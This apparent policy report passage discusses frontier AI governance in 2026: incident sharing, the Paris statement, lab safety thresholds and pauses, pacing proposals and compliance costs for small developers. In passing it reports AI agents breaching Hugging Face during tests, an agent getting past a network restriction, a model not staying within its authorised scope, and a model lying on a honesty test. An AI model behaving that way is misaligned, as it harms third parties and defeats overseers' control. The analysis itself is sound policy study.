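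But a warning helps only if the next incident has a similar cause and the recipient acts on it. Several of the cases involved tests run by the same contractor, which makes a common cause more likely. If the contractor made the same mistake for several clients, the accidents could look like a failing of the whole industry, and checking one set-up might have prevented more than one of them. However, the tests could also have gone wrong for different reasons, and each lab remains responsible for watching what its own agents do.

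Meta, by contrast, had at least a general warning, because the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure were both public by August. Its case is evidence about the value of warnings only if its incident resembled the earlier ones. If it did, news alone wasn't enough to prevent it, perhaps because public accounts leave out the details an engineer would need.

The contractor's case also shows that when labs share an evaluator to save money, one error can affect all of them. The labs could reduce this risk cheaply by writing contracts that allow the contractor to warn every client as soon as it finds a fault. This would particularly help smaller developers, because warnings shared only within the Forum don't reach them, even if they use the same contractor.

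These are case reports, mostly written by the companies involved. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented, because METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, published their own reports alongside OpenAI's on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. For other incidents, readers depend mainly on what the company chose to look for and disclose. A lab that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and so will look less safe.

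There is also no comparison group of similar labs without an exchange, because all four labs with incidents in the table belonged to the Forum. Comparing 2026 with earlier years wouldn't help much either, since the agents had become far more capable in the meantime. Outsiders could at least see whether the exchange was in use if the Forum published the number of warnings each year, the typical time from discovery to warning, and the number of members that changed something in response. None of these figures would reveal a weakness. Companies have other reasons for caution, including doubts about what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other, but the figures would reveal very little about any one company.

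### What the Paris statement adds

Governments tried to set their own terms on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) opens by reaffirming a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Its signatories thus committed to wide access as well as safety, although most of the promises concern safety.

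ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control over an AI system. They would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks.

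The repository could be the most useful part for smaller entrants, because developers outside the Forum could look up how other models had performed and which tests their makers had used. Standard formats would also solve some of the problems OpenAI and Anthropic had in comparing results. But if each company decides for itself what counts as sensitive, the results that rivals most need to see may stay private.

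The signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study whether a special international mechanism is needed. Governments also plan confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could reveal incidents that a company prefers to keep quiet, which an exchange between companies can't do. But Libnanews (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gives neither a timetable nor penalties. Without a reporting deadline, a company that waited 84 days to tell a government would not clearly have broken the agreement.

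The United States, which didn't sign, sent its Treasury secretary to the meeting. It had already declined to back a narrower French plan for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico Europe. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the Senate that the United States wanted to follow its own approach and wait for the results of its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the plan vaguely defined and worried about needless bureaucracy. France intended to raise the plan again with the other G7 countries in December.

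## Release thresholds, delayed releases and what rivals did

Release thresholds are more demanding for a lab than an incident exchange. By the end of 2025, a dozen companies had published safety policies, most of them built around such thresholds. Events in 2026 then put several of these policies under pressure.

### What twelve safety policies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies as they stood in December 2025. Twenty companies had by then promised to write one, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All twelve published policies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. They agree less on the parts that could stop a launch:

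| Element | Policies that include it | Companies whose policies lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for safety evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

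The fourth row matters as much as the first, because a lab that tests half-heartedly can stay below any threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had all five elements, while Cohere, one of the smaller developers, had none. Cohere would therefore have to do much more than OpenAI to meet a common rule based on the incumbents' existing practice, as critics of such rules expect.

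Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Only six mention AI that automates AI research, the danger that most worried the heads of the leading labs in 2026. Meta's policy covers only cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

Policies that cover the same danger can set different thresholds. For cyberattacks, as for other dangers, OpenAI has two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new one. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. Meta classifies a model by how far it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. G42 has a single level, which a model reaches when it "could facilitate cybersecurity threats".

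Suppose a new model lets ordinary criminals carry out well-known attacks at a tenth of the usual cost. It would easily cross G42's threshold, as would many weaker models. OpenAI would probably class it as High and could sell it with safeguards. Meta's decision might depend on whether the criminals could have done the same with tools they already had.

The biological thresholds are more alike, but they also differ in the baseline a lab compares its model with. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's wording, which concerns people with basic technical training, names no baseline. Because OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, a rival's new release can't make OpenAI's own model look less dangerous, as it might under Meta's wording.

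The law has so far made thresholds common but not uniform. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds. The European code of practice asks its signatories to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Both let each company choose its own levels.

### Thresholds that gave way

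Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases in which a lab seems to have relaxed a threshold when it got in the way of a product. It draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the labs' policies.

xAI's policy had the clearest threshold, a number. If a model lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, xAI would not deploy it. A week after publishing this rule, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was for coding, so the threshold didn't apply.

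OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as High for cyberattacks. On Gallagher's reading, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it couldn't robustly measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

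Google's case concerns a missing evaluation. Its policy promises new evaluations after a material gain in performance. In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, raising the mode's score on a reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluation of the older model covered the update, and later that Google had done additional evaluations. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

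These cases are good evidence that a threshold is weak when the company that wrote it also interprets it. They are poorer evidence of corner-cutting, because none shows that a lab acted out of fear of a rival. A lab might interpret its rule loosely because it thinks the danger is small, or because it wants the revenue.

There is also little evidence that the policies work when labs do follow them. According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found that the policies' effectiveness is uncertain and that outside checks on compliance are still limited. She also points out that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the companies are worth hundreds of billions.

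### What happens to a threshold when a rival ignores it

OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, relaying a report in Fortune, called this a major change from a policy that had barred the release of any model above "medium" risk. Adler complained that the revision also dropped testing of fine-tuned models (versions trained further for a particular use).

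The competitor clause is defensible because once an equally dangerous model is on sale, attackers can use that one, so a lab that holds its own back loses customers for little extra safety. But the clause ties OpenAI's threshold to its least careful rival, and if every lab had one, a single reckless release could loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI would also be judging its competitor's safeguards just when it had most to gain from finding them inadequate.

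Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy previously committed the company to put the matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Two people at Anthropic explained why. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "enormous" pressure to declare that a model lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

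Karnofsky's account is among the best evidence for the corner-cutting claim because it comes from inside a lab and concerns motive. It is also somewhat convenient for that lab, which was loosening its own rule. If he is right, a strict threshold that binds only one lab can bias the test it relies on, because the people running the test strongly want a low score. Common thresholds would ease that pressure by holding rivals back too, but each lab would still want a low score for its own model, so someone outside the lab would have to run the test.

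Gallagher accepts that the pressure is real but doubts that Anthropic responded well to it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to satisfy the law, so its detailed commitments remained voluntary. She nevertheless concludes that the old policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone", which is close to the argument for a common rule. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that labs would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. A common rule protects a lab from being overtaken, but it does less to relieve pressure from investors who want quick returns.

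### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 the labs held back real work, and said so:

| Date of announcement or report | What the company held back | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra would reach its Critical level for cyberattacks |
| 18 August | OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
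| 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | It had disclosed breaches during its own tests a month earlier |
| 15 September | Meta had delayed its Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network restriction |
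| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January | It wanted better security and alignment |

Most of these dates come from the companies' own statements. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from The Wall Street Journal.

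No shared threshold triggered any of the seven cases, but OpenAI's own threshold at least partly triggered the one on 7 August. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, so the possibility that Astra had reached that level was a reason to stop work that lacked them. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, while reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The threshold delayed some work and limited what customers got, but it didn't prevent the model's release. In most of the other cases, a lab had found a fault in its own models or tests.

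Three companies slowed down on their own within four months, though one would expect few to do so if fear of rivals kept labs from being careful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Anthropic had already held back another model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

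So competition doesn't rule out restraint. The pauses that followed an incident are still weak evidence of how labs ordinarily behave, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's network has legal and reputational reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do. Most were also short. Testing the corner-cutting claim would require knowing how much longer the labs would have paused if their competitors had stopped too, and the dates alone don't show that. In its statement, OpenAI complained of having to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which hints that rivals' conduct matters, but it was arguing for common standards at the time.

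### Whether rivals matched the restraint

While OpenAI held back, its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for a slowdown. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) cites the Financial Times' view that these releases had helped restore Google's standing in the race.

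Google can't have built Argon in the two days after OpenAI's retreat became public, so the launch doesn't prove that Google exploited the gap. Google could have chosen the date with OpenAI in mind, but no public evidence shows that it did. The simplest reading is that rivals carried on with their existing plans, which is roughly what Gan's race model predicts when one lab slows down only slightly.

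Labs were quicker to match each other's promises about oversight, as they did with embedded evaluators. Amodei's theory of why this happens is what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies take more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. If he is right, competition for staff pushes labs towards the caution that competition for customers discourages.

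However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, so Anthropic doesn't need to lead in capability. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example while behind, but says the effect is weaker.

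The promise that spread fastest has also been weaker in practice. According to Zvi, the labs have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators can still find things that a company might not want made public. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A lab can therefore be speeding up overall even while it calls for a slower industry and pauses some of its work.

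### Amodei's plan and its critics

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) based its September call for a slowdown on two recent developments. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the danger.

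He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He described some forms of the second as "legally challenging" without government support.

Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) pointed out that no two of the lab heads who supported a slowdown proposed the same thing. Elon Musk wrote only that Amodei was right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. He asked why such a company should be trusted to set the pace.

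Governments were less receptive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", making the same argument about China that critics make about smaller entrants.

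Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party would test each model, and the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.
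3. Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
4. A lab would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. The authorities could block a model that reached a given capability without matching safety and security.

The fifth principle would be a true shared threshold, enforced by someone other than the labs. The fourth is an unusual form of pacing because it restricts how a lab uses a new model in its own research, so customers would not necessarily have to wait for the model.

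Anthropic first imposed a milder version on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and similar work, in addition to several dozen who have already moved. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, and says no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

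Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what each measure would achieve. The figures are medians, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
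| 60- to 90-day wait for everyone | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining, by contrast, pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days in the model, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research goes on. The waiting period delays dangerous capabilities more because it recurs with every new model. Amodei and Lifland may both be right about the six weeks, since a company can lose ground to its rivals through a delay that does little to slow AI as a whole. But if its research goes on almost as before, the company may not lose much ground either.

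Tech Trenches raises the simpler problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. Anthropic kept releasing products over the same weeks, including two new models on 9 November. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

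Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that investors saw no great cost in the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the prospectus had disclosed a delay five weeks earlier.

### OpenAI's capability limit and Google's position

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal. The company wants evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and thresholds that a lab may pass only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI argues, in almost the same words as the supporters, that shared standards would let progress continue without penalising the more careful labs.

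It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a limit of this kind on 22 November, which labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he didn't specify the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it.

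A single number such as perplexity is harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "uniquely enable", but labs would have to calculate it in the same way. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first gives each correct token a probability of 1/16 and the second gives each of its shorter tokens 1/4, their perplexities are 16 and 4. Labs could correct for this, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

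Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between labs and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second weakness matters more for a limit, because a lab could stay below the limit and make its models more capable in other ways. OpenAI has published its own perplexity record to start a common measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures. If other labs published theirs, each would learn how close its rivals were. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge makes a race more dangerous unless an agreement is already in place.

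A limit on capability alone would put smaller entrants at fairly little disadvantage, because a lab below the limit could keep advancing until it caught up with the incumbents. At that point, it too would have to prove that its safeguards are sufficient. Lifland objects to thresholds of this type because he doubts that anyone can yet judge without dispute whether a model is safe enough. He would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research.

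Google DeepMind has put most of its effort into an outside body. Its co-founder and chair, Demis Hassabis, called the direction of Amodei's first essay correct and pointed to a plan he had published in July, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Under the plan, labs would give their frontier models to an industry-funded standards body up to 30 days before launch. Participation would be voluntary at first, but labs would later have to take part to sell the model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Infobae contrasts this body with Anthropic's embedded evaluators, whom the company itself hires.

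Amodei preferred a federal agency empowered from the start to block releases, while Altman preferred an international forum, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams that any of these schemes would require.

Hassabis no longer runs the lab day to day. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero". The interview was published on 29 November, the day before the two proposals appeared. He said that AI was helping Google to build better AI and that people would keep overseeing the process, but he offered no waiting period.

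## What safety requirements cost smaller developers, and what customers have paid

Most of the schemes labs and governments proposed in 2026 would add outside tests or proof of safeguards, and critics expect the cost to fall hardest on small developers. Few published figures could test that claim, and many of those come from people with a stake in the answer.

### What it costs to test a model

Running a model through standard tests costs little by an AI company's standards. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), average costs ranged from $13 for the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 for the most expensive. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts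 one pass through a software benchmark at more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models, and a developer may need dozens of passes while building a product.

Some researchers who publish such figures also propose a cheaper method. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that testing one model on a selected fifth of the tasks cut the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. A safety evaluation may not allow the same saving, because its purpose is to find rare dangerous failures, not to estimate an average. The same study found that the methods that best estimated the average were not the ones that found failures soonest.

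These figures are all for tests of ordinary capability. Testing for dangerous capabilities also takes people, such as a biologist who can judge whether a model's instructions would work and engineers who can get the model to do its best. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that OpenAI took on in November 2026, is putting six people inside the company for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At a salary of about €425,000, which Anthropic once advertised for a specialist in attacking models, those two person-years would cost €850,000 in wages alone. Other outside tests are much smaller. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, which would cost about €49,000 at the same salary.

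The labs don't pay the full cost of outside testing. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors pay the rest, and by August 2026 METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The incumbents therefore get some of the best-known outside testing almost free. A smaller entrant couldn't count on this, because an evaluator with limited staff will probably choose the most capable models. If a rule required every developer to get outside tests, many would have to pay a commercial assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many assessors are small and can come to depend financially on the companies they judge.

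### An estimate for a whole model

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most detailed public estimate of what a developer would spend per model on compliance. The organisation, which recommended stricter rules in the same document, estimated the cost of meeting a demanding early draft of the European Union's AI Act. That draft would have required internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. The organisation assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and a second external evaluation after failing the first.

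The table adds up its components. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Cost as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
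| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society calls these costs negligible, and they are, compared with the cost of building a model. But the figures also fit the pattern critics describe, of a proportionally heavier burden on smaller developers. Investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, while compliance cost rises by only 72%, so compliance cost as a share of investment is about 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest.

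The gap is wider as a share of revenue. At an exchange rate of $1.10 per euro, the cost for the largest model is about $1.6 million. That is 0.008% of annual revenue for an incumbent that makes $20 billion a year and 3.1% for a developer that makes $50 million. A 3% cost would hurt a company with thin margins, but it would rarely determine whether a well-funded one survives.

A newcomer would probably pay more than this. The Future Society counted only the work that the draft added for companies that already had teams testing their models by attacking them, and a developer without such a team would have to build one. The estimate also leaves out the cost of waiting. If a start-up spending $4 million a month had to hold a finished model for a month until an evaluator was free, the delay alone would cost it more than twice the $1.6 million.

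Investigating an incident can cost even more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $6 million, or 12% of annual revenue for the developer with $50 million. Few small developers run enough agents to need an investigation that large, but a common rule requiring an investigation after every serious incident would need to allow for this difference in scale.

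### Other estimates and the people behind them

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites higher percentages for the AI Act, with estimates of up to 17% on top of development costs, or up to €400,000 per system. Those two figures match only if the project costs about €2.4 million, which is tiny next to a frontier model. The 17% and 0.07% figures may therefore represent the same number of euros for products with very different development costs.

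The largest figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist estimated that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions and doesn't measure any developer's compliance costs.

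The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thinks AI legislation could cost the economy billions of dollars, but calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". The AEI author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to estimate the hours they would need as compliance officers, but their answers are no substitute for a company's accounts. No developer seems to have published a full account of its spending on safety evaluations and compliance. Audited figures from even a few companies with revenue between $20 million and $1 billion would be more useful than all the estimates above.

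Supporters of regulation argue that the cost of safety requirements matters less because training is so expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reasons that a developer with enough computing power to build a risky model also has the resources to face scrutiny. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For a company that wants to reach the frontier, $1.6 million is about 0.2% of the cost of such a run. The argument is weaker for developers that stay well behind the frontier or cheaply adapt someone else's model, if the rules cover them at all.

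### Which developers the laws cover

American lawmakers have mostly spared small firms. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Counting affiliates keeps a large company from escaping the duties by putting its lab in a small subsidiary.

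| Rule | Cut-off | Related terms |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | The state reviews the definitions every year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Training above 10^26 operations | A planned rewrite would let stricter state laws stand |
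| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations | Small firms may comply in simplified ways |

A run of 10^26 operations costs somewhere in the high tens of millions of dollars if the developer rents the chips. The Future Society's figure of almost €2 billion is for buying them. A company with revenue of $50 million would need outside investors to pay for such a run. If it found them, California would require a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, but not the heavier duties, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law's fines, like those duties, apply to large frontier developers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

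For now, these state laws are little evidence that safety requirements keep small firms out. The $500 million revenue threshold may not discourage growth much either. If the extra duties cost about as much as The Future Society's estimate, a developer that had just reached the threshold would spend 0.3% of its revenue on them. Testing costs were much higher in the hypothetical market in the section on economic models, where an exemption led firms to stay small.

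As chips get cheaper, California's threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more developers each year unless the state's reviews lead lawmakers to raise it. The count includes computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. A small company that adapts a very large open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) may need a lawyer to tell it whether the original developer's computation counts towards its own total.

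European law covers many more developers. The European think tank interface explains that the law's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times lower and that every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, though open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from the transparency rules. By 1 September 2026, a month after enforcement began, the European Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Answering these requests takes staff time, which large companies can spare more easily.

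The original version of the US federal FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, and would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI that helps build its successors. A developer above the thresholds might then have to satisfy several state laws as well as the federal one. Large firms complain most loudly about such a patchwork, and it would mostly affect them as long as the state thresholds stay where they are.

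### Standards without an exemption

A legislature can exempt small firms because it has to consider them. Private standards are often written by companies that already comply, and small firms are exempt only if those who write the standard include an exemption. Such a standard is formally voluntary, but a small developer may have no real choice if a bank won't buy an AI model without the certificate, or if an insurer charges twice as much to cover an uncertified model.

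The Pentagon's security scheme for contractors shows how much a compulsory standard can cost small firms. Help Net Security's *How AI can fix cybersecurity compliance* (2026), which comes from a vendor with an interest in the subject, cites a Pentagon estimate that a small contractor pays roughly $105,000 over three years for assessment alone, before any spending on security measures. The vendor puts the full first-year cost of a compliance programme at between $50,000 and well over $300,000. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase that would have required outside assessments and began a review meant to ease the burden on small and midsize businesses. Contractors must still meet the underlying standards and submit self-assessed scores. The Pentagon had a reason to listen to small firms because it buys from them, and a body run by their competitors might not have the same incentive.

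The European code of practice is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool for complying with the binding rules of the AI Act and a possible guide to what regulators elsewhere will expect. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, which is harder for a company without a large legal department.

Which developers a standard covers matters as much as whether it is voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits for companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, including companies that significantly extend another developer's model. Defining coverage by capability makes sense for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer earns. But this definition would cover some developers that every revenue cut-off in the table exempts. If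 customers or insurers adopted it, a young company could need a full audit before it had any income.

To remedy this, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators offer free evaluations and a safety accreditation that helps a firm win customers or lower its insurance costs. The same pressure that makes a private standard costly would then reward firms for taking part. Someone would still have to pay for the evaluations, and if the largest labs did, they would probably want a say in the tests.

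### Access to restricted models

In 2026, labs also began to limit who could use their most capable models, which can keep a company out even if it can afford compliance. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what a developer must do as capability rises, but contain little about who may obtain that capability. The lab that built the model therefore decides.

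Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses its Mythos model to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that members share technical information and best practices, and that they received exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any publicly available system. Foxxe Labs, a little-known site whose figures need confirmation, reports in *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative* that Anthropic later widened the project to 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

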